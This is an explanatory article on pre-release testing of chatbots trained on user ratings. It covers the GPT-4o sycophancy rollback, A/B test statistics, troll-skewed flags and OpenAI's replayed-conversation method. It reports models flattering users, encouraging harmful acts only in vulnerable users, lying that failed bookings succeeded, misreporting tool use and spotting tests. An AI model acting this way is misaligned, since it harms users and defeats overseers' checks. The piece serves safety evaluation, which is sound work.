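To test for flattery, the developer can ask each factual question twice, once plainly and once after stating a wrong belief as a user might. The extra errors in the second version measure how much the stated belief sways the chatbot. To test its judgement, the developer can present the same business plan as the user's own and as a stranger's, then compare the chatbot's assessments.

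Ordinary questions should be tested too. In *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), training models to be warmer raised their rate of wrong answers by 7.6 percentage points on ordinary questions and by 11.0 points when the user had stated a false belief. If a model's tone becomes friendlier, its factual accuracy should therefore be checked again. Han and colleagues report that training on hearts at Meta AI increased hearts most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship, so flattery tests should include these kinds of conversation as well as quiz questions.

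The developer needs to test refusals with two sets of requests, ones the chatbot should refuse and harmless ones that look dangerous, such as how to kill a frozen computer program. Training on thumbs-down feedback about refusals can make the chatbot more willing to answer both. If the developer measured only needless refusals, a chatbot that never refused would get a perfect score.

To check for false claims, the developer can list the subjects with the most flags per conversation and ask both models open-ended questions about each, in several wordings. Multiple-choice questions are easier to score but can give a different result, as they did in Hillel and colleagues' study. The list should also include a few subjects that an attacker would care about, even if those subjects received few flags.

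### GPT-4o in April 2025

OpenAI's update to GPT-4o went wrong without any trolls, as far as the company's two statements show. Many users sincerely liked agreeable replies.

OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. According to OpenAI, the new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. By Sunday it was clear that something was wrong, and that night OpenAI changed the *system prompt*, the instructions the model receives with every conversation, to reduce the harm. On Monday it began restoring an earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

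#### How the reward changed

The update combined the new reward based on thumbs with changes to the use of memory and fresher data. OpenAI's early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial alone, but that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose the main reward gives an honest reply 1.0 and a flattering one 0.8, and a new reward gives them 0.5 and 0.9. If the new reward has 20 percent of the weight, the honest reply still scores higher, 0.90 to 0.82. A second change that adds another reward with the same scores and weight would also be harmless by itself. With both changes, the main reward has only 60 percent of the weight, and the flattering reply scores higher, 0.84 to 0.80.

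This is why the twin should include every other planned change and leave out only the flags. OpenAI hasn't published such a comparison, so nobody outside the company can tell how much of the problem came from the thumbs feedback. In its first statement, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. In its second, it said only that user feedback had "likely" amplified the shift.

#### Why the checks didn't stop it

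OpenAI's automated test results generally looked good, but none of its release tests measured sycophancy. The company also ran an *A/B test*, which gives randomly chosen groups of users different versions of a product and compares their responses. People who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt "slightly off", but OpenAI released it anyway because of the positive user response, and later called that the wrong decision.

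The two public accounts differ on how specific the warnings were. OpenAI wrote that its hands-on testers had not explicitly flagged sycophancy. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), reports that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found the version too eager to validate users. Three employees told the reporters that the team created a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. If this account is right, OpenAI had a fairly precise warning but no rule for what to do with it.

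The rollback didn't fully solve the problem. OpenAI returned to a version from late March, which Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe as sycophantic too. Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, had complained that "the last couple of" updates made the chatbot too flattering. OpenAI didn't want to lose the March version's improvements over its predecessor in mathematics, science and coding.

#### What OpenAI promised and what it did

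OpenAI promised to treat behaviour problems, such as deception and unreliability, as reasons to block a release, even when A/B tests look good. It also said it would add sycophancy tests, give more weight to hands-on testing, sometimes let volunteers try a version first, and announce even small updates with their known limitations. In its first statement, it said it was revising how it uses feedback to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction.

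Some critics wanted the developer to go further and use binary feedback only to measure models, not to train them. Neither statement promised that. The proposal would have removed one likely cause of the problem, but it wouldn't have caught the flattery, because the A/B test already measured thumbs and the result was favourable. Thumbs are most useful as a measurement when the model hasn't been trained on them and the developer has other tests that could outweigh them.

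OpenAI's later models are less sycophantic by its own measurements, as reported in InternetUA's *Штучний інтелект починає сперечатися з людьми* (2026), a Ukrainian news report. In targeted tests, the rate of sycophantic replies fell from 14.5 percent for GPT-4o to less than 6 percent for GPT-5, released in August 2025. In actual use, it fell by 69 percent for free users and 75 percent for subscribers.

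OpenAI continued to use user feedback. In December 2025, Altman told employees to improve ChatGPT through "better use of user signals", according to *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google* (Schechner, Jin and Hagey, 2025). The longer text of this Wall Street Journal report, reproduced in *As Google Gains In AI, OpenAI Is Racing To Fend It Off* (Low, 2025), adds that OpenAI had adjusted its training to keep those signals from becoming too powerful. It also describes a second source of user feedback used for GPT-4o: the side-by-side comparisons that ChatGPT showed people millions of times a day. Some employees had warned that relying too much on such signals could make the model unsafe.

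Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13, 2026, when 0.1 percent of users still chose it every day. Some of those users objected strongly, and a developer who relied on their ratings alone might have kept the model.

### What an A/B test can detect

An A/B test can also miss a problem when too few people react. Meta AI's test of hearts had at least a million prompts in each group, and about 0.1 percent of replies got a heart. With the lower weight on hearts, the new model got 9.7 percent more of them, or about 1,097 per million replies compared with 1,000.

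The difference is 97 hearts. If each heart is independent, the standard error of the difference, which measures how much it would typically vary by chance, is

√(1,000 + 1,097) ≈ 46

The result is therefore 2.1 standard errors from zero, which gives a p-value of 0.034. If the two models were equally good at earning hearts, a gap at least this large would appear in about 3.4 percent of tests. The 95 percent confidence interval for the increase runs from about 0.7 to 19 percent of the original rate.

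Even that is probably too optimistic, because Meta assigned users to the groups but counted prompts as if each came from a different person. A user who sends many hearts therefore adds many data points that aren't independent. If this raised the variance by just 17 percent, the result would no longer be significant at the usual 0.05 level. The 28 percent increase at the higher weight is much more secure.

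Such a test would miss an attack on one subject. A subject that makes up 1 percent of prompts would get about ten hearts in each group, and one group's count would have to reach 21 for the difference to be significant. A subject that makes up one prompt in 1,000 would get about one heart in each group. For an 80 percent chance of detecting a 10 percent change in hearts, a developer needs about 1.6 million prompts per group overall, or 1.6 billion to detect the same change on that smaller subject alone.

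#### Manipulated thumbs can approve their own result

More users would not help if the thumbs-down feedback itself is misleading. Suppose 10,000 people ask about a politician, and 300 of them are trolls who flag every accurate answer. The other 9,700 are helpers, who flag 1 percent of accurate answers and only 3 percent of false ones, because most of them can't tell when an answer is false.

| Answer the chatbot gives | Flags from helpers | Flags from trolls | Total |
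|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 97 | 300 | 397 |
| False | 291 | 0 | 291 |

If training on the trolls' flags makes the chatbot switch to the false answer, total flags fall by 27 percent, so the A/B test shows an improvement. A larger test would only make the developer more confident in the wrong conclusion. Removing known trolls from the test helps, but the filter will probably miss the same accounts it missed before training.

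The same thing can happen with sincere users, since OpenAI used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings both to train and to test GPT-4o. Annotators can provide a check that doesn't depend on those ratings by reviewing a random sample of each group's replies, provided they judge accuracy and flattery rather than just choose the reply they enjoy more.

### Models that single out a few users

A chatbot can also learn to behave badly only towards people who will reward it for doing so. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) reports this effect in experiments with simulated users.

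They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model with safety training. It talked to the simulated users, other language models supplied the users' reactions, and the researchers trained it with KTO on the best- and worst-rated conversations. They then repeated the process with the new model. The experiments covered four situations:

- In therapy conversations, users wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs, and liked replies that encouraged them.
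- In booking conversations, the booking tool failed, but users couldn't see the error and disliked hearing about it.
- In advice conversations, users were unsure whether to try something harmful, and were happier afterwards if they did.
- In political conversations, users liked replies that agreed with them.

Within a few rounds, the model learned to encourage drug use, claim that failed bookings had succeeded, leave out the risks of harmful choices and agree with extreme political views.

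At first, every simulated user rewarded such behaviour, which isn't realistic. The researchers therefore repeated the therapy experiment with a group in which only 2 percent of users could be won over this way. The model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in those users while giving the other 98 percent appropriate advice. It could do this because the conversations contained clues about the user's character. Training favoured using these clues because encouraging everyone would get many thumbs-downs and encouraging nobody would miss some thumbs-ups.

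Standard tests missed most of the harmful behaviour. Even when all the users had rewarded harmful replies, the trained models often scored no worse than the original on public tests of sycophancy and toxicity. When only 2 percent of users had done so, the difference in scores disappeared. Averages hide such behaviour because if 2 percent of users are vulnerable, a model that harms all of them and nobody else still behaves well in 98 percent of conversations. A test that includes no vulnerable users would not detect the harm.

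#### Remedies that partly backfired

Williams and colleagues mixed publicly available safety data into the training examples, up to 75 percent of the total. This did little to reduce the harmful behaviour in the therapy conversations, but it improved the model's scores on the public tests, so the model looked safer than it was.

In one study, researchers used GPT-4o-mini to filter harmful conversations out of the training data. This often helped, but no version of the filter worked best in every setting. In conversations about booking travel, the model stopped lying about failed bookings and instead began talking users out of travelling, which the filter was less likely to catch.

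The study used simulated users, and the descriptions of the vulnerable ones said or implied that they were gullible. The researchers report that the effect remained when the text didn't say so, and that they found similar behaviour in Gemma-2 models of up to 27 billion parameters. These are small, old models, and the researchers trained them until the ratings stopped improving. The results show that targeting can arise from ordinary-looking thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, but not how often it happens in commercial chatbots.

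The study's most useful recommendation for developers is to inspect the model's replies to the kinds of conversation used in training. Annotators can start with the thumbs-up conversations where the new model's replies differ most from its twin's. It also helps to repeat a request with only the user's character changed, for example from independent to easily led. If the model's advice becomes riskier, an average score won't be enough to approve the model.

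### Replaying real conversations

Marcus Williams and Micah Carroll, who worked on that study, have since helped develop a test at OpenAI that uses past conversations. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes the method. The company takes recent ChatGPT conversations, removes identifying details and the old model's last reply, and has the new model write a new one. Other models then check for unwanted behaviour. After release, OpenAI runs the same checks on actual conversations to see how accurate the predictions were.

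The method doesn't require anyone to rate the new replies, so trolls can't skew the result with their ratings. It also gives the model few signs that it is being tested. GPT-5.2 classified 5.4 percent of real conversations and 5.1 percent of replayed ones as tests, but it recognised some traditional tests almost every time.

OpenAI applied the method to about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. Its predictions were typically off by a factor of 1.5, so it might predict 15 occurrences per 100,000 messages for a fault that actually occurred ten times. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues examined 13 cases in which the rate of a fault had changed by at least half. The method correctly predicted the direction of the change in 12 of them, compared with 7 for OpenAI's existing tests on difficult prompts.

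The method was less useful when little had changed. For GPT-5.4, it did no better overall than assuming that every fault would be as common as in the previous model. The largest error concerned calculator hacking, in which the model used a browser tool as a calculator but told the user it was searching. The method predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 messages, and the true rate was 35.2. Most of the largest errors seem to have come from differences between the test system and the real one, and OpenAI expects to be able to reduce these differences.

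A more basic limit is that, according to OpenAI, the method can't be expected to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. A chatbot that targets 2 percent of users would do so often enough to be measured, if the checks could recognise what it was doing, but a false claim about a local politician might be too rare. The developer can deal with that by replaying only conversations about the most-flagged subjects, though the result would no longer estimate how common the fault is overall.

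Developers without a large log can use public conversations. OpenAI's predictions were off by an average factor of 2.44 when it used 100,000 conversations from the WildChat collection, compared with 1.75 when it used its own recent data.

### When to stop a release and when to undo it

Developers should set the limits before seeing the results, because a bad score is easy to explain away when users like the model. The table suggests limits for a chatbot trained on flags.

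| Check | Reason to stop the release |
|---|---|
| Trusted labels | The model is no better than its twin overall, or is clearly worse on a sensitive subject |
| Flattery | Stating a false belief changes its answers more often than it changes the twin's |
| Refusals | It answers more harmful requests than the twin |
| Subjects with many flags | It makes a false claim that the twin doesn't make |
| Simulated trolls | An attack that a likely opponent could afford changes its open-ended answers |
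| Replayed conversations | A serious fault becomes more common, or a new one appears |
| Hands-on testing | Testers report a problem that no existing test measures |

The last rule would have applied to GPT-4o. The developer should hold the release until someone has designed and run a test for the reported problem, but a tester's unease alone should not block it permanently.

Some checks will fail by chance. If the developer compares 50 subjects and each has a 5 percent chance of a false alarm, there is a 92 percent chance of at least one false alarm. When a check fails, the developer should delay the release and repeat the check once on a larger set of new examples. The developer should accept that result, because repeating the check until it passes could hide a real problem.

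A model that passes can go to 1 percent of users first. Annotators should judge a random sample of its replies every day, because thumbs-ups can be misleading. In April 2025, a rise in them would have looked like good news. If 5 percent of replies are normally bad, a sample of 400 should contain about 20 bad ones. Finding 40 would be a good reason to stop the release, because that is far outside the usual variation. Annotators can also check smaller samples on sensitive subjects, and a single confirmed case of dangerous advice that the twin doesn't give should be enough to pause the release.

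To roll back quickly, the developer should keep the previous version ready to run and name someone who can order the switch, even at a weekend. The previous version needs to have passed the same checks as the new one, including any added since its release, or users may get a milder form of the same fault. Until the switch is made, a change to the system prompt can limit the damage.

The developer also has to withdraw any reward model trained on the suspect flags, since it could reproduce the fault in the next version. The developer should keep users' ratings of the withdrawn chatbot out of training until annotators have checked them, because after a release like GPT-4o's, many of the thumbs-ups would be for flattery.
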